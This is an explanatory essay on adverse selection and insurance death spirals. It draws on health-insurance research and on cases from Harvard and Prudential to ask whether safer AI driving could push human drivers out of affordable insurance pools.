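# Could adverse selection in insurance and other pooled markets force people to hand work over to AI?

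## What is adverse selection, and why might AI set it off?

In insurance and other markets where many people pay the same price, adverse selection occurs when the people who join or stay at that price cost more, on average, than those who stay out. Their costs push the price up, which gives the cheaper members a reason to leave, and the price rises again when they do. Economists call this loop a death spiral, and most of their examples come from health insurance.

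A similar loop might arise where artificial intelligence (AI) takes over risky work. Suppose AI drives more safely than people do, and the most careful drivers switch to it first. The people still driving would then have a worse average record, and their premiums could rise until many of them had to stop. Whether this could happen depends on how insurers set prices and on who leaves the pool when a cheaper alternative appears.

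### How insurers price a pool

A risk pool is a group of people or firms whose expected losses an insurer averages to set a shared price. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A driver with a 5 percent chance of a $10,000 crash this year has an expected loss of $500. The insurer can't predict which drivers will crash, but with thousands in the pool it can predict the total fairly well. A larger pool makes the price steadier but doesn't by itself lower it. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Pooling* (2017), a guide to American health insurance, points out that a large pool with many unhealthy members will still have high premiums, because premiums depend on the members' average cost.

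The premium has to cover more than the expected loss. An exercise in Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* shows the arithmetic. Each insured unit produces 0.25 claims on average, at $100 a claim, so the expected loss is $25. Fixed expenses add $10. A further 20 percent of the premium goes on costs that vary with it, such as sales commissions, and 5 percent on profit, which leaves 75 percent of the premium to pay for the first two items:

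premium = ($25 + $10) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = $46.67

Expected loss makes up little more than half of that price. Customers are willing to pay the rest because they dislike uncertainty.

Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, start from the principle that premiums for a future period should match the losses and expenses expected from those policies, plus the target profit. So if the membership of a pool changes, the price has to change too. Most goods, such as bread, cost the seller the same whoever buys them, but an insurer's costs depend on who its customers are. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, treat this link between demand and cost as the distinguishing feature of insurance markets.

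### Akerlof's used cars

The modern theory began with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at a sum of money equal to its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold.

No cars are sold. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. Buyers value a car of that quality at 0.75, which is less than the price. Cutting the price does not help, because owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them and the average quality falls in proportion. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality is *p*/2, and a car of that quality is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer.

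In insurance, customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared that year, explains that a common premium is too high for people at low risk, just as the used-car price is too low for owners of good cars. Akerlof's own example was medical insurance for Americans over 65. As the premium rises, the people who still apply are those most certain that they will need treatment, so the average health of applicants worsens, and there may be no premium at which an insurer can break even. Akerlof cited a 1956 survey in which hospital insurance covered 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 and 31 percent of those over 65. The drop fits the theory, but it could also be explained more simply by people losing their employer's group policy when they retired.

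This kind of sorting does not always destroy a market. The people who join or stay in a pool can also cost less to cover than those who stay out, which economists call advantageous selection. Einav and Finkelstein describe research on long-term care insurance in which cautious people were more likely to buy a policy and less likely to enter a nursing home.

### Risk rating and community rating

Differences in risk cause trouble only when the price does not reflect them. Under risk rating, an insurer charges each customer a premium based on that customer's measured risk. Car insurers do a good deal of this. *Insuring Vehicles as they Transition from Human-Driven towards Autonomous* (2025), a working paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, lists the factors they use, including age, years of experience, driving record, past claims, location and credit score. Most of these factors concern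 the driver. In 1922 the actuary A. L. Kirkpatrick called the driver "by far the greatest hazard" in motor insurance, and complained that nobody had a satisfactory way to tell good drivers from bad.

Some differences in risk are not reflected in premiums, either because insurers cannot see them or because the law forbids insurers to use what they know. Under community rating, everyone in the pool pays the same or nearly the same premium whatever their risk. The US Affordable Care Act moves toward this by requiring an insurer to pool all its individual customers in a state when it sets premiums, so that healthy members help pay for sick ones. Pauly's *How private health insurance pools risk* describes a conflict between insurers, who need premiums tailored to each buyer to cover their costs and avoid adverse selection, and policymakers, who tend to think it unfair that people at higher risk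 should pay more.

Finer pricing can drive customers out of a pool, as a small example from Einav and Finkelstein shows. One tenth of customers have an expected cost of 20 and would pay up to 30 for cover. Six tenths cost 5 and would pay up to 20. Three tenths cost 4 and would pay up to 7.5. At a single price of 6.2, the average cost, everybody buys. Now suppose the middle group are all women, the other two groups are all men, and insurers may price by sex. Women pay 5. The men's average cost is 8, which is more than the lowest-cost men will pay, so they drop out. Only the men who cost 20 remain, and their premium has to rise to 20 to cover their costs. Nobody's risk has changed, but a large group of fairly safe customers has moved to a pool of its own, which is roughly what people would do if they switched to AI.

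### The argument, step by step

The "human pool" means the people who still do a task themselves and whom insurers price as a group. "Delegation" means letting an AI system do the task and make the decisions involved in a person's place. The argument has eight steps, which require quite different kinds of evidence.

1. AI does a task with a lower expected loss than people do. Accident and claims records can test this, if they compare AI and people under similar conditions. The crash record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is the obvious place to look.
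2. Insurers charge less when AI does the task. Actual premiums are the evidence here, since a safer record does not pass straight through to the price. In the textbook exercise above, halving the expected loss cuts the premium from $46.67 to $30, or by about 36 percent, because the fixed expenses stay where they were.
3. Some people switch. Adoption figures show how many, and studies of how customers respond to prices help to show why.
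4. The people who remain are costlier on average. To establish this, someone has to compare the earlier claims of those who switched with the claims of those who did not.
5. The premium for the human pool rises. This needs a series of premiums for human performance alone, with other causes of inflation taken out.
6. The higher premium drives out more people, the safest of them first, and the two previous steps repeat. The history of insurance pools that collapsed or survived bears most directly on this.
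7. The ability to return decays, as skills fade and training closes down. Research on the loss of skills is relevant, and so are cases where people tried to take back work they had automated.
8. Human control shrinks. The standard here is meaningful human control, a condition in which a system responds to human reasons and some person can understand, direct and answer for what it does. The evidence is partly conceptual, and it draws on the theory of gradual disempowerment, according to which people could lose influence piece by piece without any single seizure of power.

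The fourth step matters more than it may seem to. A healthy person who drops health insurance saves the whole premium and takes on a small risk, while a sick person takes on a large one, so healthy people have the stronger reason to leave. A motorist who switches to AI is in a different position because the alternative also has a price. If all human drivers pay the same premium, careful and careless drivers save the same amount by switching. If premiums reflect each driver's risk, careless drivers save more because they were paying more, and their departure would lower the average cost of insuring the remaining human drivers. The safest drivers would leave first only if something besides the premium drew them away, which might be their caution or having the money to buy a new car.

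A closer precedent may be a market that splits in two. The American Academy of Actuaries considered what would happen if some health plans could ignore the rules of the Affordable Care Act. Healthy people would move to the exempt plans, and average premiums in the regulated pool could end up far above those outside it. Easy movement between the pools would make this worse, and the payments insurers make to one another to even out their risks work only within a single pool. Driving has begun to split in a similar way. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo insures its cars as a fleet, much as a taxi company does, which puts them outside the pool of private motorists. But the exempt health plans would be designed to attract healthy people, with leaner benefits and premiums that vary with health, whereas driverless taxis take good and bad drivers alike as passengers.

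Selection can also occur among the users of AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) models insurance for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In its model, when every customer of a product pays the same price, low-risk customers leave and the premium rises towards the cost of the riskiest uses. The paper offers this as evidence about how to design such a market, not as an estimate of real premiums. If real insurers priced agents this way, though, the AI premium would rise too, which would weaken the second step.

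### Two reasons to switch

People might leave the human pool because AI has become cheaper, even though their own premium has not changed. This is the relative price effect. Or the human premium might rise because of who has left, which is the selection effect.

In a simple example that ignores expenses, 300 drivers each pay $1,000 a year for insurance, the average of their expected losses. One hundred have an expected loss of $600, 100 of $1,000 and 100 of $1,400. Cover for AI-driven cars then becomes available at $500, and 90 drivers switch. If 30 leave from each group, the premium for the other 210 stays at $1,000. Everyone might eventually switch in this way, ending human driving, without anyone's premium having risen. The premium rises to about $1,171 if all 90 come from the safest group, and falls to about $829 if they all come from the riskiest.

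Only the second case, the selection effect, can produce a death spiral, because the premium rises and each rise can drive more people out. The relative price effect is ordinary competition. It may empty the human pool just as thoroughly, but the people who stay pay the same premium as before.

We can't tell the two effects apart by counting how many people have switched, or from a rise in the human premium alone. When customers leave, an insurer has to spread its fixed expenses over fewer policies, which raises the price regardless of which customers left. Repairs and claims also become more expensive for unrelated reasons. *Insuring Vehicles as they Transition from Human-Driven towards Autonomous* cites a 22 percent jump in premiums within a year in some American states as of 2024, and attributes it to rising claims and repair costs along with regulatory hurdles.

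### Predictions for traditional cars

Some published forecasts already suggest that AI could price people out of driving. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) collects conflicting forecasts. Some scholars expect premiums for traditional cars to rise once autonomous vehicles reduce accidents. One forecast is that insurers will charge owners "far more" to run a traditional car, creating "a huge consumer push for driverless cars". This matches the fifth and sixth steps in outline. But the forecast is based on autonomous cars producing fewer claims, and it doesn't explain why that would raise the cost of insuring anyone else. Adverse selection is one possible explanation.

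Other analysts whom Weil and colleagues cite expect premiums to fall because fewer crashes mean smaller medical and repair bills, though the change may take years to become noticeable. In Fortune (2015), Donald Light of the research firm Celent said that premiums could drop by as much as 60 percent over the following 15 years. Dorn (2025), in *Self-driving cars*, still warned readers not to count on cheaper cover soon.

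Weil and colleagues point out that with fully autonomous vehicles, liability for a crash will probably pass from the driver to the manufacturer, and a large manufacturer can bear that risk itself without buying a policy. A motorist deciding whether to switch may then never see an AI premium, and would instead compare an insurance bill with a fare or purchase price that includes the expected cost of crashes.

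The two forecasts can both come true. As safer vehicles replace human drivers, the average premium across all cars can fall while the premium for the remaining human drivers rises. You can't tell from figures for the whole car insurance market whether premiums are rising or falling for people who still drive.

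## How does a death spiral work, and when does it stop?

A higher premium for human drivers would not by itself end human driving. The spiral could stop after a round or two and leave a smaller pool that covers its own costs. Some of the clearest work on when a spiral stops is about American employers who let staff choose between a generous health plan and a cheaper one.

### Two health plans

*Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) begins with an employer whose staff are either low or high risks. The more generous of its health plans costs more for both groups and is worth more to both.

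| | Cost in moderate plan | Cost in generous plan | Extra cost of generous plan | Extra value of generous plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risks | $40 | $60 | $20 | $15 |
| High risks | $70 | $100 | $30 | $40 |

High-risk people should be in the generous plan, because they value it at $40 more than the moderate plan and it costs $30 more to provide to them. Low-risk people should be in the moderate plan, because they value the generous one at only $15 more and it would cost $20 more to provide to them.

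Suppose everyone starts in the right plan, and each plan charges its members' average cost. The moderate plan charges $40 and the generous plan $100. A high-risk employee has to pay $60 more for coverage worth $40 more to them, so they move to the moderate plan. The other high-risk employees do the same, and the generous plan empties. Each move reduces medical spending by only $30, but the employee saves $60 because the moderate plan's premium reflects the low costs of the people already in it.

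Once the high risks join, the $40 premium has to rise. If the two groups are equal in number, it rises to $55. Going back to the generous plan would still cost a high-risk employee an extra $45, so nobody goes back. Low risks now pay $15 more than before, and high risks have lost a plan that was worth more to them than it cost.

The outcome depends on the share of high risks, though. If they made up more than two thirds of the staff, the moderate plan's premium would reach $60 before all of them had moved to it. The difference in premiums would then be $40, and the high risks still in the generous plan would have no reason to switch.

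### Where the premium gap comes from

Cutler and Zeckhauser's general model replaces the two groups with a continuous range of sickness. A person's sickness, *s*, is their expected spending in the generous plan. *V*(*s*) is how much more the generous plan is worth to that person than the moderate plan, and it rises with *s*. In the moderate plan, that person costs α*s*, where α is about 0.9.

Everyone whose *V*(*s*) exceeds the difference in price chooses the generous plan, so a single cut-off in sickness divides the staff. If *G* is the average sickness of people in the generous plan and *M* the average in the moderate plan, the premiums are *G* and α*M*, and the gap between them is

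*G* − α*M* = (1 − α)*M* + (*G* − *M*)

The term (1 − α)*M* is a true cost difference, the money saved by giving the moderate plan's members cheaper care. The term (*G* − *M*) is the effect of selection, and it exists only because sicker people have chosen the generous plan. In the two-group example, the $60 gap is a $20 saving on each low-risk member plus $40 from selection.

The market is in equilibrium when *V*(*s*), the value that the person at the cut-off places on the generous plan, equals the charged gap. The cut-off would be efficient if *V*(*s*) equalled that person's own extra cost, (1 − α)*s*. The charged gap is usually much larger than this cost, so too few people choose the generous plan.

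Suppose, for example, that *s* is spread evenly from $0 to $10,000 and α is 0.9. Wherever the cut-off falls, the two groups' averages are $5,000 apart, and the price gap is $5,000 plus 5 percent of the cut-off. If people value the generous plan at 70 cents for each dollar of *s*, everyone should have it, because it costs only 10 cents more to provide. But only the 23 percent of staff with *s* above about $7,700 will pay the gap. If people value the plan at 50 cents, even the sickest person will pay no more than $5,000, and everyone leaves the plan.

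Cutler and Zeckhauser reserve the term "death spiral" for a plan that empties completely, but the loop itself may stop well short of that.

### Why a shrinking pool can settle

Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, use a diagram with two curves to show when the spiral stops. One curve shows how much the generous plan is worth to the person at the cut-off, and the other shows the premium gap that cut-off would produce. Both normally rise as the cut-off moves toward sicker people.

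Suppose the healthiest member of the generous plan leaves. The remaining members cost more on average, so the gap grows, say by $20. The healthiest person still in the plan is a little sicker than the one who left, so they value it more. If they value it at $50 more than the person who left did, they stay, and the loop stops. If they value it at only $10 more, they leave too, and the gap grows again. An equilibrium is stable when the value curve is steeper than the gap curve where they cross. Autor's lecture notes, *Adverse Selection, Risk Aversion and Insurance Markets*, explain that a small shift in enrolment then corrects itself.

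Many markets settle at a smaller pool because the people who most want to be in it stay. Each departure raises the price, but the people who remain are less willing to leave.

Autor also notes that the gap does not have to grow when people leave the generous plan. Someone at the cut-off is healthier than the average member of the generous plan and sicker than the average member of the moderate plan, so their move to the moderate plan raises both averages. In the invented example above, the two increases are almost equal, so the gap barely changes. Cutler and Reber expect the gap to grow where medical spending has a long tail of very expensive patients, because those patients become increasingly concentrated in the generous plan. They had data only on the distribution of actual spending, not expected spending.

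This brake works only if people who leave bring their risk into the other pool. It would be missing if the alternative's price did not depend on who joined, as with going uninsured or perhaps riding in a driverless taxi.

The diagram also separates an initial shock from the selection that follows. If an employer cuts its subsidy for the generous plan, staff pay more for it and some of the healthier ones leave at once. The remaining members are sicker, so the premium rises further and more people leave, until the curves meet again at a smaller pool. If the curves no longer meet, the plan disappears, as Harvard University's generous plan did in the 1990s.

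How long a death spiral takes depends on how insurers set prices. If they can predict who will leave, and people can switch plans freely, the market moves straight to its new equilibrium. If insurers set each year's premium from the previous year's membership, the pool shrinks in steps. Premiums that climb year after year are therefore partly due to slow pricing, and a well-informed insurer might reach the same premium in one increase.

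### Demand and cost curves

Einav and Finkelstein draw a similar picture for a single policy that people either buy or go without. Their demand curve ranks people by how much they would pay. In the simplest case, a person would pay their own expected loss plus a risk premium, the extra amount they will pay to avoid uncertainty. The marginal cost curve shows the expected loss of the last person to buy, and the average cost curve shows the average expected loss of everyone who has bought.

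Under adverse selection, the people most willing to pay for insurance cost the most to insure, so marginal cost falls as more people join. Average cost falls too, but it stays above marginal cost because it still includes the expensive people who joined first. Competition pushes the price to where average cost meets demand. Some people go uninsured because they would pay more than their own expected loss but less than the price.

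A simple example shows how a spiral can run and then stop. Suppose people's expected losses are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, and everyone will pay up to $100 more than their own expected loss. An insurer first charges $500, the average for the whole population. People with expected losses below $400 refuse, and the rest cost $700 on average, so the insurer raises the premium to $700. Then everyone below $600 refuses, and the average rises to $800. The premium keeps rising, to $800, $850 and $875, but each increase is half the one before, and it settles at $900. By then four fifths of the population have dropped out, but the remaining fifth can stay insured indefinitely.

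If the risk premium had been $500, nobody would have left at the starting price, whereas with no risk premium the price would have climbed towards $1,000 and the pool would have emptied. A market is more stable when people have similar expected losses, or when they will pay a lot to avoid risk. For human driving, the equivalent of the risk premium would be the amount people will pay, above their own expected crash costs, to keep driving themselves.

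A market unravels completely when average cost is above demand at every possible pool size. Insurers then can't sell at a price that covers their costs, even if everyone would pay more than their own expected loss. Einav and Finkelstein note that this can happen in the simplest case if the riskiest people are certain to suffer a loss. Those people face no uncertainty, so they will pay no more than their expected loss.

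Some people value insurance at less than their expected loss plus the insurer's expenses, so it isn't wasteful for them to leave the pool. And under advantageous selection, average cost falls as the pool shrinks, so premiums never start to spiral upward.

### When no price will work

Einav and Finkelstein keep the terms of the policy fixed. A real insurer losing its safer customers could try a different policy, perhaps with less cover or a larger deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays). Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, worked out when no policy or menu of policies could attract customers and still cover its costs.

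Each person in Hendren's model has a private probability *p* of suffering the same loss. If a policy appeals to someone with a given *p*, it also appeals to everyone whose *p* is higher. The insurer therefore has to charge enough to cover that whole group. There is no trade if, for every *p* below 1,

[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*u*′(*w* − *l*) ÷ *u*′(*w*)] ≤ *E* ÷ (1 − *E*)

Here *E* is the average probability of loss among everyone whose risk is *p* or higher, *w* is wealth and *l* is the loss. The ratio *u*′(*w* − *l*) ÷ *u*′(*w*) measures how much more an extra dollar is worth after a loss than without one. The left side is what a person would pay for a very small amount of insurance, and the right side is what it would cost if everyone at least as risky bought it too. If nobody will pay that much, no insurance is sold.

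Hendren expresses the obstacle as an implicit tax. Suppose people's chances of loss are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Someone with a 50 percent chance is pooled with riskier people, whose average chance is 75 percent. Fair odds for that person would be 1 to 1, but the pooled odds are 3 to 1, so insurance costs three times the fair price. The markup is smaller for riskier people, but the price never falls below double the fair price, so this market can exist only if someone would buy insurance with a tax of at least 100 percent.

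Hendren then estimated the tax for real markets. A survey had asked older Americans how likely they were to experience events such as entering a nursing home, and Hendren compared their answers with what later happened. He used insurers' underwriting guidelines to identify the people insurers would have rejected. Those people's answers predicted their losses better than the insurers' information alone. A market for them would have opened only if they had accepted an implicit tax of 82 percent in long-term care insurance, 66 percent in disability insurance and 42 percent in life insurance. For people insurers would accept, the estimated taxes were smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

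The tax figures depend on assumptions about how people's survey answers relate to their real beliefs, and assume that those beliefs are right on average. But the pattern helps explain why insurers reject people instead of quoting them a very high price. Someone who has had a stroke may know how hard they will work at physiotherapy, or whether their children will look after them. An insurer would struggle to check either, so any price would attract mainly the people with the worst prospects.

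So a market can fail without a series of premium rises. In principle, some human drivers could lose their cover because insurers refuse them, before any spiral appears in the price data.

Attar, Mariotti and Salanié, in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, a comment on Hendren's paper, extend the result by ranking buyers according to how eager they are to buy. An insurer stays out of the market if no buyer will pay more than the expected cost of serving everyone at least as eager as that buyer. This version suits driving better because the people most eager to keep driving may not be the most dangerous.

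### Competition over the terms of a policy

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) describes another kind of collapse, which can occur without a steadily rising price. In the model, insurers compete on both the amount of cover and its price, and only customers know whether they are high or low risks.

A single policy for everyone cannot last, because a rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower price. Low-risk customers switch because they seldom need the missing cover, while high-risk customers prefer to stay. The original insurer is left with the customers who are expensive to insure, and it loses money.

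If the market settles at all, it settles on two policies. High risks buy full cover at a price that reflects their own risk, and low risks buy a cheap policy with so little cover that high risks don't want it. For example, suppose people have $100 and might lose $64 of it, with a 10 percent chance for low risks and 50 percent for high risks. Suppose also that they value money by its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk. A policy priced fairly for low risks can then pay out only about $7 of the $64, because any more would draw high risks away from full cover at $32. This leaves low risks with almost no protection and doesn't benefit high risks.

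Even this arrangement fails if high risks are rare. When they make up 4 percent of customers, full cover for everyone costs about $7.40 per person. Low risks prefer that to their limited policy, although it costs a dollar more than their expected loss. An insurer could win the whole market by offering it, but a rival could then take the low risks by offering slightly less cover. Some rival offer can displace any set of policies, so the market has no equilibrium.

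A price spiral ends with either a smaller pool or an empty one. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's collapse, there are willing buyers throughout, but insurers always have a reason to change what they offer. *Unraveling versus Unraveling* (Hendren, 2014) proves that the market cannot fail in both ways at once. Trade is possible if some lower-risk people are willing to subsidise higher-risk people to get insurance, and any instability then comes from competition over terms. Otherwise, there is no trade, and no insurer can gain by offering a new policy.

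This instability may not matter much in practice. In the review essay *Risky Business*, Siegelman (2024) calls the Rothschild and Stiglitz model something of a dead end for the study of insurance, because its results were fragile and hard to test against data. In a later revision of the model, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko find that an equilibrium always exists once insurers and customers can choose what information to disclose. That equilibrium includes a pooled policy for everyone, with supplementary cover for high-risk customers.

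Examples of insurers using thin cover to attract low risks are easier to find. *Selection in Health Insurance Markets and Its Policy Remedies* (Geruso and Layton, 2017) describes two identical health plans that both offer poor cancer cover because each plan's insurer fears attracting expensive patients. The two plans' members are equally sick, so comparing them would show no sign of selection, yet nobody can buy good cancer cover. A car insurer worried about its remaining human drivers might likewise reduce their cover before raising their premiums.

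Adverse selection can also reduce the number of insurers. Kong, Layton and Shepard argue in *Adverse Selection and (un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets* (2023) that even where subsidies or mandates keep customers insured, firms cut prices aggressively to win low-risk customers, and fewer survive.

### Differences that everyone can see

Hendren's rejected applicants knew things that insurers could not find out, but a death spiral can happen without such private information. Cutler and Zeckhauser's arithmetic is the same whether a plan charges one price because the insurer cannot tell people apart, because the law requires it, or because an employer wants to spread the cost of illness among its staff.

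Insurers can also charge everyone a single price out of habit. Einav and Finkelstein mention employers' health plans, where age and sex are known to affect costs but insurers do not base prices on them. A researcher may then find that costlier people buy more cover even though the insurer knew who they were.

Customers don't need to know their risk precisely either. Rothschild and Stiglitz imagine that some people occasionally drink too much. Drinking affects each person's accident risk by a different amount, but each drinker knows only the average risk for drinkers. If people's estimates are right on average, the market behaves just as it would if everyone knew their exact risk.

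Einav and Finkelstein's curves therefore apply separately to each group of people whom an insurer charges the same price. Because car insurers use risk rating, any spiral among human drivers would have to come from the differences in risk that remain within each group. A regulator who barred insurers from using a factor such as age would widen those differences.

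## Have insurance pools collapsed this way?

Even in American health insurance, researchers have found only a few death spirals, and some well-known cases turned out to have other causes.

### Harvard's generous plan

Harvard University insured about 10,000 employees. From 1992 they could choose between a generous Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan with a wide choice of doctors and several cheaper health maintenance organisations (HMOs) with a narrower choice. Harvard covered much of the difference in premiums, so a family paid only about $500 a year more for the generous plan. About 20 percent of employees chose it, and that share was stable.

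Cutler and Zeckhauser report that in 1995, facing a deficit in its benefits budget, Harvard began to contribute the same dollar amount whichever plan an employee chose, so employees had to pay the whole difference in premiums themselves. Harvard also bargained hard with its insurers, and the HMOs cut their family premiums by close to $1,000, while the generous plan's premium did not change. The extra charge for a family in the generous plan doubled to about $1,000, and the plan's enrolment fell to 15 percent.

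The people who left were 46 years old on average, and those who stayed were 51. Without them the plan lost money, and Blue Cross/Blue Shield raised the premium for 1996 by about 16 percent more than inflation. That pushed the extra charge above $2,000, and enrolment fell to 9 percent. The people who left this time were again about five years younger than those who stayed, and in the year before they left, they had cost the plan 20 percent less than the average member. The plan lost money again, and within three years of the change in contributions, Harvard and the insurer agreed to end it.

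The extra charge first rose because Harvard cut its subsidy and the HMOs cut their prices, which is the relative price effect. Who belonged to the plan had little to do with it. Most of the second rise seems to be the selection effect. In Cutler and Reber's figures, the generous plan's family premium rose by about $1,000 after inflation between 1995 and 1996, while the average HMO premium fell by only about $100.

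Harvard is good evidence because the change did not reach everyone at once. Two unions, representing about 3,000 full-time staff, did not accept the new contributions until 1996. In 1995 the share of families in the generous plan fell from 25 to 21 percent among employees under the new contributions and stayed at 11 percent among the others. When the new contributions reached the second group a year later, their share fell to 4 percent. Cutler and Reber found that prices explained all of the change in enrolment over time, which suggests that a general move away from generous insurance contributed little.

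Cutler and Reber estimated that a 1 percent rise in a plan's premium cut its enrolment by about 2 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that selection made the long-run response three times as large as the short-run one.

A second Harvard plan collapsed too. BayState, an HMO that also belonged to Blue Cross/Blue Shield, lowered its premium in 1995 to compete under the new rule, but its costs didn't fall and it lost money. The insurer raised the premium by 16 percent the next year. Two thirds of the members left, and those who left had used 23 percent fewer services than the average member. BayState closed along with the generous plan.

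Much of the sorting was by age, which anyone could see, but Harvard did not vary its contribution by age, and the plans had to accept everyone at the same price.

### What the collapse cost

Cutler and Reber also asked whether the reform was worth it. They assumed that the ideal extra charge for the generous plan would equal what an HMO saves by covering the same people, which is about 10 percent, or roughly $550 a year for a family. Harvard's old extra charge was already close to this, so by their estimate all of the switching away from the generous plan was wasteful.

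They valued the loss at $165 per insured worker, or about 4 percent of premiums, if employees had nothing to replace the plan. But three of the HMOs soon offered an option that paid part of the cost of outside doctors, and 7 percent of employees took it. Allowing for this reduced the loss to about $100, or 2 percent. The published range of 2 to 4 percent of baseline insurance spending depends on an assumption about how much the sickest employees valued the plan, which enrolment data could not show.

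Cutler and Reber estimated the savings by comparing Harvard's premiums with the standard rates that the same insurers set for large employers in the area. Harvard's premiums fell by 5 to 8 percent relative to those rates. They concluded that this money came out of insurers' profits, so Harvard gained more than its staff lost, but society as a whole had a net loss from adverse selection because the savings only moved money from insurers to Harvard.

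Only 1 or 2 percent of employees a year dropped Harvard's coverage, and the rest moved to a cheaper plan. People who valued the generous plan lost it, but they still had insurance that covered doctor visits.

### A pool that closed to newcomers

The slowest collapse on record began in December 1981, when Prudential stopped selling its Coordinated Health Insurance Plan (CHIP). Prudential had sold the plan to individuals and families since 1973, and more than 200,000 people joined in 1976, the plan's best year. Prudential checked applicants' health before accepting them and set premiums by age and sex. After that, it could not drop members who fell ill or single them out for higher premiums. It could only raise premiums for the whole block, meaning all the policies it priced together. When sales ended, CHIP became a closed block.

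*Anatomy of a Slow-Motion Health Insurance Death Spiral* (Frech and Smith, 2015) follows the block until 2009. By 2008, only 681 policies were left nationwide. A man in Los Angeles who was 32 in 1980 would have paid $526 that year for a policy with a $100 deductible. In 2009, at 61, he would have paid $117,361. Ageing alone would have roughly tripled his premium, and other factors multiplied it by about 72. The average premium for an individual policy at ages 60 to 64 was then $5,755, though a typical policy had a larger deductible.

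Medical care also became much more expensive over those three decades, so Frech and Smith estimated how CHIP's premiums would have grown if the block had stayed open. Their estimate follows the growth of medical spending per person, adjusted for deductibles that stay fixed while costs rise. If the cost of treatment rises 10 percent, from $10,000 to $11,000, and the patient pays the first $1,000, the insurer's share rises 11 percent, from $9,000 to $10,000. By 2009, actual premiums in California were roughly seven times the estimate.

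Frech and Smith had both consulted for plaintiffs who sued Prudential over related matters, and some of the article's details come from an expert report Frech wrote for the case. This possible bias matters most for the yardstick, because they chose how to build it, whereas the premiums come from Prudential's rate tables and regulatory filings. But the yardstick fits the wider market well. From 1977 to 2010, the average premium for individual policies grew by 7.47 percent a year, and medical spending per person grew by 7.46 percent. A less favourable yardstick would have narrowed the sevenfold gap but not come close to closing it.

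Closing a block raises its average cost in two ways. First, some members who were healthy when they joined fall ill over time. Second, members who are still healthy can pass another insurer's health check and leave for a cheaper policy, while sick members can't. In an open plan, newcomers who have just passed a health check offset both effects. Only the second effect is the sorting that drives a death spiral. The first would have raised the average cost of CHIP's members even if nobody had left. Frech and Smith's comparison does not separate the two, so selective departures account for an unknown part of the sevenfold gap.

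The collapse took so long because Prudential subsidised premiums. From 1990 the company capped annual increases, and during the 1990s CHIP premiums grew roughly in line with the yardstick. After 2000 it loosened the caps and premiums rose sharply again. The looser caps still limited the Los Angeles man's premium, which would otherwise have been about $205,000 in 2009. Members who had become ill since joining might find no other insurer willing to take them at a reasonable price, so they could be stuck in the most expensive pool despite the guarantee that was supposed to protect them.

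Insurers and regulators know this as the closed-block problem. When insurers set renewal premiums, a 1993 California law requires them to combine a closed block's claims with those of similar plans still on sale. Prudential had no suitable open plan to combine with CHIP. An American Academy of Actuaries task force worked on the problem for five years and reported in 2004 that nobody had found a completely satisfactory solution.

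Human driving might come to resemble a closed block if young people stopped learning to drive. But new CHIP members were cheap to insure because Prudential had just checked their health, whereas new drivers are expensive to insure because they are inexperienced. Losing new drivers would at first lower the average cost of insuring the pool.

Frech and Smith contrast CHIP with two quick collapses, Harvard's and one that Sutton, Feldman and Dowd described in 2004 among the health plans of Minnesota's state employees. Each took three years and happened in a group insurance plan that was still open to new members. In their title, Sutton and colleagues attribute the disruption to "low-ball premium bids", which suggests it began like BayState's, where an insurer cut its price to win customers and then could not cover its costs.

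### Decline without a spiral

A plan can lose members for years without being in a death spiral. In *Death Spiral or Euthanasia?*, Pauly, Mitchell and Zeng (2004) studied another large university, where the generous option, Plan 100, was an old-fashioned policy that paid most of the bill from whichever doctor the patient chose. Much as at Harvard, employees in the mid-1990s were leaving it quickly for HMOs and other cheaper plans, and its extra charge had been rising for years.

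The university then tried to stop the decline. On consultants' advice, it based employees' charges on an estimate of what each plan would cost if a random cross-section of employees had joined it. This removed the effect of selection from the price gap, and the extra monthly charge for a family in Plan 100 fell from $167 to $120. Nobody new joined, and members kept leaving at almost the same rate, although departures should have slowed if selection had been driving them.

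Pauly and colleagues analysed about 65,800 yearly plan choices between 1992 and 2000. These employees responded to prices about as strongly as Harvard's had, but they also stopped wanting the kind of insurance Plan 100 offered. Apart from any price change, the odds that an employee would choose the plan fell by between 15 and 20 percent a year, and this drift sped up just as the university made the plan cheaper. The new charges delayed the decline only briefly. In the study's simulation, the plan's share by the middle of 2000 would have been virtually the same without those charges.

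They could not say why tastes changed. One of their guesses is that employees saw colleagues join managed care without coming to harm, and felt safe to follow. People could likewise hand driving over to AI because they have seen their neighbours ride safely in driverless cars, whatever happens to premiums.

Pauly and colleagues propose that a plan is in a death spiral only if it loses members and the average risk of those who remain rises. Even both together are not proof, because a new rival might appeal more to healthy people even if everyone paid a price that matched their own risk. The test is sensible, but they report no figures for how the average risk of Plan 100's members changed, so they could not apply its second half. The price cut also did not last. By 2000–01 the extra charge for a family was $174 a month, slightly more than before the reform. Frech and Smith still find the argument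 convincing, and falling membership alone is indeed not proof of a spiral.

New York was a much larger test. In April 1993 the state imposed pure community rating on insurance for individuals and small firms, which meant insurers had to charge young and old the same for a given plan. Critics predicted that young people would leave and the market would unravel. Some of the early news fit that prediction. One insurer, Mutual of Omaha, raised premiums for single men under 30 by 170 percent. Over the next two years the number of people with individual or small-group insurance fell by 2.4 percent.

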